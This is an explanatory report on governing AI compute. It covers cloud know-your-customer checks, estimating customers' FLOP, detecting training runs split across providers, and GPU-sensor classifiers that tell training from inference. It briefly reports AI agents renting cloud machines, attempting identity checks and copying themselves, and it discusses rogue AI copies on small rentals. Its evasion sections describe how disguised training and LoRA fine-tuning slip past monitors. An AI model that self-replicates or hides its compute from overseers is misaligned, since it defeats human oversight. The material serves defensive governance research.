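The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on model developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission. Regulators can check that notification, but the rule doesn't require cloud providers to identify their customers. Egan and Heim described the UK government in 2023 as wary of burdening AI companies, though interested in measuring compute. China's Cybersecurity Law requires real-name registration for services such as internet access and messaging, with no compute threshold.

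The US rule may matter more abroad than any of these, because it applies to American chips in foreign data centers. A Brazilian or Malaysian operator that wants to keep buying those chips has to be able to answer a supplier's questions about its customers.

### Where identity checks fail

Resellers are the most ordinary problem, because the provider may know nothing about their customers. Banks face the same difficulty when they hold accounts for foreign banks, and FinCEN's order describes a separate duty to run due diligence on those accounts. Egan and Heim likewise want providers to look into anyone a customer sublets compute to. When providers rely on resellers to check customers, the checks are only as reliable as the least careful company in the chain, so a provider would have to inspect some of the reseller's records rather than accept its word that it ran the checks.

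Shell companies can get past screening because screening lists contain only known names. Legal 500's *When Sanctions Evasion Becomes An AML Problem* (2026) describes how the Russia-linked A7 network had an intermediary appear as the paying company on each transaction, so the documents the bank received did not name the real customer. The companies they did name could be properly registered, and the goods could be real.

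Egan and Heim hoped that a federal requirement for companies to report their beneficial owners, which began in January 2024, would help providers identify their customers. But in March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider dealing with an American shell company must rely more heavily on what the company discloses. Egan and Heim also suggested government spot checks, which are realistic for the small number of customers who rent thousands of GPUs but not for everyone who rents a few.

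KYC does even less against stolen credentials. It establishes who opened an account, so a thief who takes over the account appears to be a verified customer. A long-standing customer with a high spending limit may be a better target than a new one. Catching the thief depends on noticing a change in how the account is used.

A person can pass an identity check with a real passport and then let an AI agent use the account. The check will not stop the workload from starting, but it gives investigators someone to question.

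### Whether AI agents can pass

The models tested in RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in spring 2025, could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, performed best.

This is some evidence that identity checks were an obstacle at the time, but it is weak evidence about agents at the end of 2026. In the Palisade tests, models became much better at installing working copies within nine months, and they could improve at passing identity checks just as quickly. An agent that can produce a convincing image of a passport may still fail if the provider compares the passport number with a government record or requires a live interview. Identity checks can't stop an agent at a provider that doesn't run them, and the November rule doesn't require them for a two-GPU rental.

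### Privacy and cost

Cloud customers pay partly for confidentiality, and Egan and Heim expected a strong reaction from industry to any scheme that seriously reduced it. They cite the 2016 dispute over the FBI's request for Apple's help unlocking a phone. But they argue that KYC needs no access to code or data. Companies already give their identity and ownership details to banks, and providers already record chip-hours for billing.

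Requiring identity documents is reasonable for a company spending $48 million. It is harder to justify for a student who rents one GPU for a weekend and would have to trust another business not to lose them. But a rogue copy of an AI would be running on small rentals, so a threshold high enough to exempt the student would also exempt the copy. Verifying only a payment method and a phone number would be less intrusive, but the check would be easier to pass.

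Egan and Heim expected KYC for compute to cost far less than financial-crime compliance, on which financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022, according to an estimate they quote. They reasoned that KYC for compute would affect only a handful of customers and a few large providers. The November rule already applies more widely than that, since an overseas data center may have to document who owns its customers to show that none of them is covered.

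They also warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who value privacy might move to providers in countries with looser rules, and they recommended aligning the rules with other governments. Controlling the chips gives the United States some leverage over foreign providers, but it also gives those providers a reason to look for chips elsewhere.

Spending on compliance does not guarantee that the checks work. Egan and Heim recount that US banks largely ignored the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Large institutions still fail after decades of practice. FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services in August 2026, two months before its order against Bank of America. Cloud providers would start with less experience, under a regulator with less experience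 of supervising them.

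## Measuring a customer's compute and adding it up across providers

A limit on compute can be enforced only if someone can work out how much a customer has used. A provider can get a rough figure from its billing records and a better one from chip readings. When a customer spreads work over several providers, someone has to combine the providers' records.

### What a provider records

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of six providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and held six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already collect most of the data they need to measure compute, because they have to bill customers and keep the hardware working. The table lists the main records and whether a provider can still get them when it rents out bare metal.

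| Record | Use in measuring compute | On bare metal |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips | Sets the maximum speed | Available |
| Hours rented | Sets the maximum total | Available |
| Network layout and traffic between servers | Shows which machines can work together, and which do | Available |
| Traffic into and out of the cluster | Shows whether machines elsewhere may be taking part | Available |
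| Power draw | Separates busy machines from idle ones | Available |
| Activity of GPU cores and memory | Gives the share of peak speed in use | Difficult to collect |
| Operation counts by number format | Measures the arithmetic directly | Difficult to collect |

The provider also knows how much storage it has allotted to a customer, but storage is a poor indicator of how many FLOP the customer uses. Operation counts by number format are the most sensitive data. Heim and colleagues note that providers do not usually measure individual customers in such detail and would need to explain doing so in their terms of service.

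Some operators log GPU counters across a whole system. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) uses records from the Perlmutter supercomputer that cover core activity, memory use, traffic between GPUs, energy and temperature. According to the study, operators and users rarely use the full range of these counters.

On a virtual server, the provider can read the counters through the software it runs beneath the customer's. Bare metal has no such layer, so the provider has to rely on billing, network and power records. Power draw rises sharply when a chip starts working, but not in proportion to the amount of arithmetic it does.

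Resellers cause a different problem. Suppose a reseller rents 2,000 H100s from a large provider and divides them equally among 40 customers. The provider's records show one customer with 2,000 chips, and only the reseller knows that 40 customers have 50 each. If both companies report to a regulator, the regulator will count the same chip-hours twice unless the reports identify the machines.

Confidential computing hides a customer's code and data, but not how much compute they rent. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reviews what Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise their cloud customers. All three offer encryption and confidential computing. Microsoft's customers can keep their own encryption keys, and Amazon states that its staff cannot read customer data on its confidential system, even during maintenance. These promises cover content, and a provider still needs to know which chips a customer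 used and for how long to bill them. However, Heim and colleagues found that no major provider publishes exactly how it measures and invoices use, so outsiders cannot check how detailed the usage records are.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

The basic estimate is:

FLOP = GPUs × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Suppose a customer rents 512 H100s for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. At the peak speed for 16-bit numbers, the total is:

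512 × 2,592,000 × 989 trillion = 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 20% utilization the customer does 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and at 50% it does 6.6 × 10²³. Both figures are below 1% of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the provider can rule out a run of that size on this account from the bill alone. For a large customer whose maximum is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same utilization rates give a range of 6 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶, and the provider cannot tell whether the customer has crossed the 10²⁶ threshold.

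Utilization is often lower than providers might assume. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) report in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* that training jobs on a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks, while engineers consider 35–50% healthy. A provider that assumed 40% for those clusters would have estimated about twice the compute the jobs actually used.

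Telemetry can replace the assumption with a measurement. GPUs do most AI arithmetic in tensor cores, which are built to multiply matrices. Pedersen and colleagues calculate utilization by multiplying the share of clock cycles in which these cores are busy by the chip's clock speed as a share of its maximum. If the cores are busy in 30% of cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilization is about 24%. The method requires no change to the customer's program and does not slow it down.

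They compared these estimates with the utilization that the training software reported for 608 jobs on H100s. Both averaged about 25%, and the two figures for a job typically differed by 6.2 percentage points. The gap was below 5 points for jobs on 768 or more GPUs but reached 12 points for jobs on 16. It averaged 3.6 points across the 144 jobs that used 512 GPUs.

If the counters give 24% for the 512-GPU account, the estimate is 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. An error of 3.6 points either way gives a range of 2.7 to 3.6 × 10²³, much narrower than the range from billing records. But the jobs came from an NVIDIA research group with no reason to distort the readings, so they are weak evidence of how reliable the readings would be for a customer who wants a low count.

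Several other errors remain:

- The counters record how busy the tensor cores are, whatever number format they use. An H100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers, so a reading of 24% could mean 3.2 × 10²³ or 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The provider needs the operation counts by number format to tell which.
- GPUs process matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill the gaps with zeros. The counters include this wasted arithmetic, which averaged 2–3% for large matrices of convenient dimensions.
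- The total covers everything the customer ran. A month's rental may contain one training run, thirty small ones or a chatbot, so the total is only an upper limit on any single job.

Asking the customer for its own figure may not help, because a customer can declare a badly wrong total without intending to deceive. For one 288-GPU job in NVIDIA's data, the training software calculated 54% utilization, while the counters measured 26%. The software's formula was wrong for the model's design and overcounted its arithmetic about threefold. After engineers corrected the formula, the software calculated 18%, still 7 points below the counters' measurement.

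*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an operator could use an upper limit on unexplained chip-hours to prove that it has followed a rule. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check it, for example by repeating part of a declared job in a data center that both sides trust. The operator then shows that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

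The 512-GPU account has 368,640 GPU-hours. If inspectors can confirm how 90% of them were used, the rest allow at most 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart think this argument would be hard to make with most methods of checking workloads, and that a mutually trusted data center would be hard to achieve. The argument is also weaker if a developer can train one model across many sites, because the unexplained hours may be harmless at each site but enough in total to train the model.

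### Detecting a job split between providers

In banking, structuring means breaking a large transaction into smaller ones that each stay below a reporting limit. Compute structuring splits a computing job in the same way. The parts may run one after another or at the same time, on different accounts or with different providers. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization would take about 57 accounts with 512 H100s each.

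Heim and colleagues consider splitting between the data centers of one provider relatively easy to detect, since that provider holds all the records. Detection across providers is harder. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method for it, based on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
- Providers can record chips, hours, network traffic and similar measurements for each workload without reading customer data.
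- Providers verify who their customers are.
- Providers report large workloads to each other or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training a model within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist would be satisfied if the method forced a hidden run to take three years or more, because by then other developers would have moved ahead and regulators would have had time to react.

The procedure combines the providers' records as follows:

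1. The provider asks what the workload is. If the customer declares training, the provider records it as training.
2. Otherwise, the provider compares three figures with set thresholds: the maximum total FLOP, the FLOP per second and the bandwidth between servers. A workload above all three counts as training, and one above only one or two as "potentially training". A workload below all three counts as non-training.
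3. Whoever holds the combined records collects each customer's flagged workloads for every period of time.
4. They add up the workloads that ran one after another.
5. They add up the workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
6. They combine the sequential and parallel workloads. If any of these totals exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed exceeds a set limit, an inspector looks at the customer.

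The threshold for flagging a single workload has to be far below the legal threshold, since many smaller workloads may together exceed the legal one. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging workloads at 10²⁴. They would set the limit on computing speed low enough that training a frontier model below it would take three to four years. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP in three years requires about 1.06 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the peak speed of roughly 1,070 H100s.

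Suppose one customer rents 512 H100s from each of three providers for 30 days. Each rental can perform at most 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough for each provider to flag it. If network records show large transfers between the three clusters, the clusters' combined speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second makes the customer due for inspection. Their combined maximum over the 30 days is only 4% of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the speed triggers the inspection, not the total. Without shared records, each provider sees only its own cluster, which is well below the speed limit.

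Network traffic is useful evidence because ordinary parallel training requires machines to exchange updates about as large as the model after every batch of data. Seferis and Fist argue that a training job should normally send nothing to the outside world, so any large transfer would be suspicious, especially if it recurs at regular intervals. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also suggests checking which IP addresses a cluster communicates with, but describes detection as difficult unless providers share information.

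Seferis and Fist defend the method by reasoning through cases. They ran no experiments and report no detection or false-positive rates, so "likely feasible" is a judgment about the design, and nobody can yet compare the method with a measured alternative.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the paper suggests. It accepts extra inspections on the assumption that few companies can afford frontier training. But renting 1,070 H100s at $3.39 an hour each costs about $2.6 million a month, far less than a frontier training run. A company that serves a chatbot from three large clusters and copies data among them could set off the same alarm as a split training run.

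A provider could reduce the number of inspections by first ruling out workloads that are clearly inference, but the method would then depend on accurate workload classification. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the defense against structuring fails if customers can disguise training well enough to fool each host. Seferis and Fist reply in effect that a disguise can add activity but cannot remove the compute, speed and bandwidth that training needs, so a large workload will exceed the thresholds anyway. That is a good reason to expect few missed cases, but only if inspectors check every flagged customer, including those that a classifier has labeled as inference.

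The method also depends on identity checks, because it adds up workloads by customer. Two shell companies with the same owner count as two customers unless someone has identified the owner. Network traffic might connect jobs that the companies run in parallel, but ownership and payment records matter more when the jobs run one after another under different names.

Heim and colleagues expect the threshold to discourage structuring. If it is slightly above the compute used for current models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each part below it, and there may not be that many with enough capacity. The argument is much weaker for a run twice the size of the threshold, which would need three providers. It also weakens over time if the threshold stays fixed. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute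 needed for a given capability by about two thirds each year. What takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years.

### If the parts hardly communicate

Seferis and Fist identify parallel training with almost no data exchange as one case where their method fails. Researchers have trained small models with about 500 times less communication than usual, but the experiments Seferis and Fist discuss used only four servers with eight GPUs each. They argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave detectable traffic at frontier scale. For a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, a full update is about 1 TB.

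*Distributed and Decentralised Training* is more pessimistic. It concludes that low-communication methods make parallel structuring significantly more feasible, although its likelihood in practice is uncertain. It also concludes that work on KYC and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to keep up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an even more skeptical view from Mueller, who regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing. He thinks governing it would require total control of the infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. This is a stronger objection to controlling every use of AI than to monitoring a few very large customers. The disagreement about large customers is over how long frontier training will keep needing big clusters with fast connections.

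*The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do if distributed training can be done on clusters that nobody monitors. They could limit the memory of these clusters or reduce their maximum size, which would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Internet providers could look for transfer patterns typical of distributed training, though a competent adversary might be able to hide them. Governments could also assign detection to intelligence agencies.

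### What providers would have to share

To add up a customer's workloads, providers would need to report at least:

- an identifier for the customer
- the type and number of chips, and when the customer used them
- the estimated total and speed of the computing
- the volume, timing and destination of large data transfers
- the result of the workload classification

Code, training data and model weights are not on the list. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing legal names with customer identifiers. These have to match across providers, so a trusted party must assign them based on verified identities and ownership. The largest customers would still have limited anonymity, since other companies in the industry could probably guess who was using 29,000 GPUs.

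Direct exchange of customer records between providers raises competition problems. Google develops its own AI models, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to other developers, so they could learn from the records when a rival had started a large training run. Heim and colleagues warn about commercial sensitivity and antitrust law. Reporting to a central body would reduce this problem, as long as the body did not pass individual records back to the providers.

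U.S. constitutional law makes it easier for the government to obtain simple usage figures than access to content. Lu argues that customers may have little Fourth Amendment protection for compute metrics, because they share them with the provider in the ordinary course of business, but a stronger privacy claim for data they have encrypted. The First Amendment probably allows the government to demand routine figures such as processing power and training time, but is more likely to prohibit it from making providers build tools to decrypt customers' data or make subjective assessments.

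Lu's main example is the Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024. Besides giving a foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, providers would have had to identify models with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The draft did not explain who would judge this or how. Providers can report chip-hours and transfer volumes without having to judge the model.

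EU privacy law creates further constraints. A provider needs a legal basis for using personal data for a new purpose, and records without names must meet a strict standard before they count as anonymous. The European Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the customer's home country, which would exchange some information with the US government. This requires an agreement with each country, and a customer could still use a provider in a country without one.

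Regulation may also drive customers away from cooperating providers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that if US law continues to let Chinese companies use American clouds, the US government keeps some insight into what they do. Under the Remote Access Security Act, export regulators could require cloud providers to verify that buyers and end users are unrestricted or licensed. Regulators would then know more about the remaining customers but might know less about any who left.

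### Proposed remedies and what exists so far

Heim and colleagues propose a secure technical system that would let providers exchange information without exposing individual customers. They suggest that providers might report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For coordination between countries, they recommend a body similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Access to advanced chips could depend on taking part.

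Similar kinds of reporting and data sharing already exist. Cloud providers share customer information with other companies to prevent fraud and assess credit risk. The EU has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and their incoming and outgoing data traffic. At 10.2 kilowatts per eight-H100 server, 500 kilowatts is enough for roughly 390 H100s. Banks have long reported suspicious transactions to governments. So companies can report such data regularly, but none of these systems combines one customer's chip-hours across competing clouds.

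Seferis and Fist describe reporting by cloud providers as only partially implemented. In June 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that US cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share customer information with the government. US export rules require some overseas data centers to answer questions about their customers, but the rules do not create a common record of how much compute each customer uses.

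## Telling training from inference with the chip's own sensors

Before anyone can add up a customer's training across several providers, each provider has to recognize training on its own machines. The easiest readings to collect for this come from the GPU itself, through NVML. Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a classifier can identify training from these readings alone, including when someone tries to disguise it.

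### Why training leaves a trace

Suppose eight H100s are training a model with 7 billion parameters, with 320,000 tokens in each batch. At 40% of peak speed, a training step goes roughly like this:

1. The forward pass takes 2 × 7 billion × 320,000 = 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about 1.4 seconds. The GPUs keep many intermediate results in memory because the backward pass needs them.
2. The backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic, or about 2.8 seconds. The GPUs also exchange their results, so that they all make the same changes to the model.
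3. The optimizer update reads and rewrites the weights and the extra numbers stored with them, about 112 GB in total. It involves little arithmetic and takes a small fraction of a second.

Over several minutes, a training job usually draws a lot of power in a regular rhythm as one step follows another, while its memory use climbs at the start and then levels off.

A chatbot uses the hardware less evenly than training does. The GPU first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time and reads weights from memory for every token, so its arithmetic units sit idle much of the time. The load also depends on when users send requests. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud in which inference drew less power than training.

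High power draw alone doesn't prove that a GPU is training. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, but a provider reading the sensors doesn't know how many tokens the customer processed. An inference server that handles three times as many tokens as a training job does the same amount of arithmetic.

Rahman and Tajdari tested a simple rule based on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. On an H100, 101 of 286 non-training configurations (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Prompt processing looked especially similar to training. They concluded that a classifier also needs to consider how the readings change over time.

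### From sensor readings to a classification

The procedure has six steps:

1. Read the sensors. Once a second, software records nine signals: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and data sent and received over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer.
2. Divide the readings into windows. A 30-second window contains 30 readings of nine signals, or 270 numbers. A new window starts every 15 seconds, so neighboring windows overlap by half.
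3. Calculate features. The classifier uses 166 numbers that summarize the window. Of these, 117 are basic statistics, such as the average and spread of each signal. Another 15 compare utilization, power and memory use with their own values up to 20 seconds earlier, which helps reveal repeating patterns. Others measure how quickly memory use grows or how much of the time the GPU is idle.
4. Run the features through a random forest. This is a collection of decision trees, 400 in this case. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the power draw varied by more than a certain amount. An algorithm builds the trees from windows whose correct label is known, and considers a random selection of features at each branch so that the trees differ.
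5. Average the trees' estimates. The result is a probability that the window comes from a training job.
6. Compare the probability with a threshold. If the probability is 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 flags the window and a threshold of 0.9 does not.

Changing the threshold doesn't require building a new classifier. A regulator looking for secret training would probably set it low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider would set it higher to avoid bothering ordinary customers.

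For actual monitoring, Rahman and Tajdari split the decision into two stages. The first separates AI from other work using all the features. The second separates training from inference, but leaves out the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed because the classifier might otherwise memorize how much power a particular chip or model typically uses. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the same two stages with measurements from outside the chip, and counts a window as training only if it contains a complete optimizer update.

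XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, was almost exactly as accurate as the random forest (98.1%). Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, reached only 89.8%. So the classifier gains a lot of accuracy from combinations of features, such as how power varies while memory use is growing. But these combinations also make a flag harder to explain to a customer who disputes it.

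### Results on ordinary jobs and new chips

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Training accounted for 867 runs, 446 of them ordinary and 421 in which they tried to disguise it. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle GPUs.

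To test the classifier, they divided the runs into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. They kept all windows from a run in the same group. Otherwise the classifier could have scored well by recognizing a window almost identical to one in its training data. The results with 30-second windows were:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
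| Accuracy | Share of all windows classified correctly | 98.2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged windows that really were training | 97.4% |
| Recall (detection rate) | Share of training windows flagged | 98.9% |
| False-positive rate | Share of other windows flagged | 3.06% |

With 5-second windows, accuracy was still 98.15%, so a provider could get a first result almost immediately.

These figures cover 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection, so they must include most of the disguised runs, although the paper presents them as a baseline without evasion. On ordinary jobs alone, the classifier made no mistakes on new runs when its training data came from all nine GPU models. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on ordinary jobs and left out one kind of job at a time, it classified the missing kind correctly 97.6% of the time on average. This test is closest to a provider's situation, because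 customers will run programs that nobody has recorded before.

Training made up 62% of the runs here. Where it is much rarer, precision will be lower, meaning a larger share of flagged windows will be false alarms.

The classifier also worked on GPU models missing from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, repeating this until each of the nine had been the test model. Accuracy was 100% on every model except the B200, for which the paper reports 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another. This suggests that a provider wouldn't need to build a new classifier every time it bought new chips. But many of the same programs had run on several GPUs, so the test is better evidence that the classifier works on new hardware than that it works on new software.

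The classifiers needed varied training data. Those trained on one data-center GPU were consistently more than 90% accurate on other data-center GPUs, but those trained on one consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-center hardware. A provider with only a few gaming cards to experiment on could therefore build a classifier that does worse than random guessing on data-center GPUs.

### Results on disguised training

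Rahman and Tajdari then played both evader and monitor over five rounds. In each round, they created training jobs intended to get past the current classifier, then retrained the classifier on examples of those jobs. This produced 20 families of disguise. To test how the classifier would handle a new kind of disguise, they left one family at a time out of its training data and tested it on that family.

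The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates in each round.

| Round | Trained on ordinary jobs only | Classifier from the previous round | Retrained, but without the family tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | Same classifier | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
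| 5, evader has the classifier | Not tested | 6–100% | 43–87% |

A classifier trained only on data from honest customers is not enough, since it missed one family completely. Retraining with that family included raised detection to 100% in every round.

On families left out of the training data, the classifier's mean accuracy was 95.2% across the 18 designed without access to it, and 92.2% across all 20. These averages count every family equally, but an evader would look for the families the classifier misses most often. It detected five families less than 90% of the time, including one from the first round that it detected 59% of the time, even though the evader had no access to the classifier.

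In the fifth round, the evader could examine the previous round's classifier. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. However, they released their classifier publicly, so a regulator that used it unchanged would give every developer the same advantage. The regulator could avoid this by retraining the classifier on its own data and keeping the new version secret.

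Of the two families in that round, the classifier detected disguised training of the full model 87% of the time, but LoRA only 43% of the time. LoRA fine-tuning saves memory by training only a small set of added weights, so it can modify a stolen or downloaded model with few resources. The classifier is therefore weakest on jobs that are also too small to stand out by size.

Detection was best on jobs that used several GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the traffic between GPUs during training, which gives an evader more to hide. None of the nine signals directly measures NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in the same server, so the classifier must be detecting the traffic indirectly, for example through power draw or utilization. There were only four multi-GPU families, and they resembled each other, so when one was left out, the training data still included three similar ones.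 The rate of at least 99.6% is therefore good evidence about variations on a known disguise, but weaker evidence about a new one.

### Why retraining helps and hiding is expensive

A disguise usually changes only some of the 166 features. If the classifier depends on average utilization, a training job that changes its utilization may evade it. Retraining adds examples labeled as training whose utilization looks like inference, so the new trees rely more on features the disguise did not change.

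Rahman and Tajdari also added features between rounds, including the total energy used and the relationship between power and memory use, which are difficult to change without doing less training. Detection of unfamiliar single-GPU families rose from 59–100% in the first round to 98–100% in the fourth. Some of this improvement may be because several fourth-round disguises combined earlier ones, so the classifier already had examples of their parts.

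An evader can run other work on the GPU or leave it idle to make the readings look less like training, but training then gets less of the GPU's time. If it gets only a tenth, the job needs ten times as many GPU-hours. The 10²⁶ FLOP run from earlier would need 290,000 H100s for 100 days instead of 29,000, and would cost about $2.4 billion instead of $240 million. Rahman and Tajdari reasonably conclude that such disguises are not economical at frontier scale.

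The argument is much weaker for small jobs. The same tenfold penalty raises the cost of fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters from $1,000 to $10,000. A criminal group could afford that, and someone using a hijacked account would pay nothing. The penalty is also smaller if the other work is something the evader wanted done anyway. Rahman and Tajdari did not work out how much training speed an evader with access to the classifier has to give up, so the penalty for the most effective disguises is unknown.

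Gargiulo and Kulp agree that NVML readings reliably reveal language-model training when the operator is not trying to deceive anyone, and that deception complicates detection. They also note that hiding LoRA fine-tuning among inference reduces the amount of training done.

### How the tests differ from a data center

The runs were short, averaging five GPU-minutes each (117 GPU-hours across 1,404 runs), whereas the fine-tuning job above keeps eight H100s busy for 37 hours. The longer job gives the provider more data. With a new window every 15 seconds, it gets about 8,900 windows per GPU and can look at all of them before deciding. If the classifier's mistakes were random, combining windows would eliminate nearly all false alarms. But if a customer's inference program resembles training, it may do so in every window, in which case more data will not help.

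The tests also left out some of the most common data center workloads. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many users at once, data processing, and predictive analytics as gaps. Commercial chatbots constantly run inference for many users at once, so the 3.06% false-positive rate was measured without one of the workloads a provider would most need to avoid flagging.

Reinforcement learning is another likely problem. The model generates many outputs, and the developer uses scores for those outputs to update the weights. The GPUs may spend much of their time generating text, which is inference, even if nobody is hiding anything. The paper's breakdown of ordinary training runs does not mention reinforcement learning.

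The largest experiments used one server with eight GPUs and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters. A frontier training run uses thousands of servers, connected by different networking equipment. Rahman and Tajdari expect such a run to remain distinctive because it involves so much communication, but they have not tested this. Their results also apply only to NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020, not to chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon.

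The disguises all used PyTorch, a standard software library for building AI models. An evader who can write low-level GPU code might have more control over the sensor readings.

Sampling once a second misses a lot of detail. In the 7-billion-parameter example, each step spans about four readings, so the rhythm may be visible, but the optimizer update falls between readings. Smaller models can complete several steps per second, so their steps blur together. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, NVML readings update tens of times per second, so a provider could sample more often. Rahman and Tajdari suggest testing how much this would improve detection.

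### When the sensors cannot be trusted

All of these results assume that the readings are genuine. That is fair for a virtual server, but much less safe when a regulator monitors a company that owns its data center, because the owner could replace the readings with ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their conclusions hold only if hardware protects the sensors.

This is an important difference from the situation Scher and Thiergart considered in 2024. They judged that classifying chip activity from measurements such as power would probably be difficult if a government was trying to cheat, but might be feasible if inspectors got temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labeled examples from the data center itself. Rahman and Tajdari's results make detection look more promising against software disguises, but don't show that it would work against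 a government that can tamper with the hardware.

Even sensors that haven't been tampered with can be inaccurate. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's stated accuracy of ±5% for NVML power readings applies to its Fermi and Kepler chips, which date from the early 2010s. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML with a smart plug on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080. For ordinary jobs, each extra watt in the NVML reading corresponded on average to 0.97 watts at the wall, although individual readings varied considerably. The plug also captured the power used by the rest of the computer, which NVML does not measure. This was 180–230 watts during some of the disguised runs, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs.

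In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues assume that the operator may have tampered with both the computer and the GPU, so they don't rely on the sensors. Instead, an outside verifier sends the GPU a calculation and measures how long the correct answer takes to come back. The answer arrives later if the GPU is busy with something else.

In tests, three kinds of calculation that use different parts of the chip each took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU. Larger models generally caused longer delays. But the GPU has to spend much of its time on the verifier's calculations, which uses extra electricity and slows legitimate work.

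A fourth test checks the GPU's memory. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data, then requests calculations that need this data at unpredictable moments. If the operator has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for a large model, the answer takes at least 350 milliseconds longer. When Monfared and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-72B on the GPU, the model displaced some of the data and the delay was clearly visible.

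This uses hardly any computing time, but it takes up three quarters of an 80 GB GPU's memory. So it would be better suited to chips that are supposed to be idle or limited to small models than to a cloud provider's ordinary machines.

Monfared and colleagues tested their method alongside inference, not training, and did not calculate false-positive or false-negative rates. The delays are evidence that a GPU is busy or short of memory, but not of which job it is running. The method and the NVML classifier therefore solve different problems, and a regulator that distrusts the operator can't simply replace one with the other.

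### Identifying the model behind inference

A classifier that distinguishes training from inference is useful against someone fine-tuning a stolen model, but not against someone who only runs it. Even a perfect classifier would label a rogue copy answering requests as inference, which is correct but doesn't show that the copy is unauthorized.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) checks claims about the size of a model running inference. It uses Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for analyzing GPU programs, to measure the arithmetic and memory traffic of individual operations, which depend on the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers. The method then searches for a model size that fits the measurements but breaks the claimed limit. For example, a vendor's claim to run a model with at least 70 billion parameters is suspect if a smaller model could produce the same measurements. The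 method can also check a maximum size, which would be relevant to a licence that allows only small models.

sept-usc's *Wave*, the code that accompanies the paper, tests this on three NVIDIA GPUs, including the H100. In the tests, the claimed limit is either 25% below or 25% above the model's actual size, and the method has to recognize which claims are true. That is a fairly wide margin, since a vendor could substitute a model 10% smaller than promised without the tests showing whether the method would notice.

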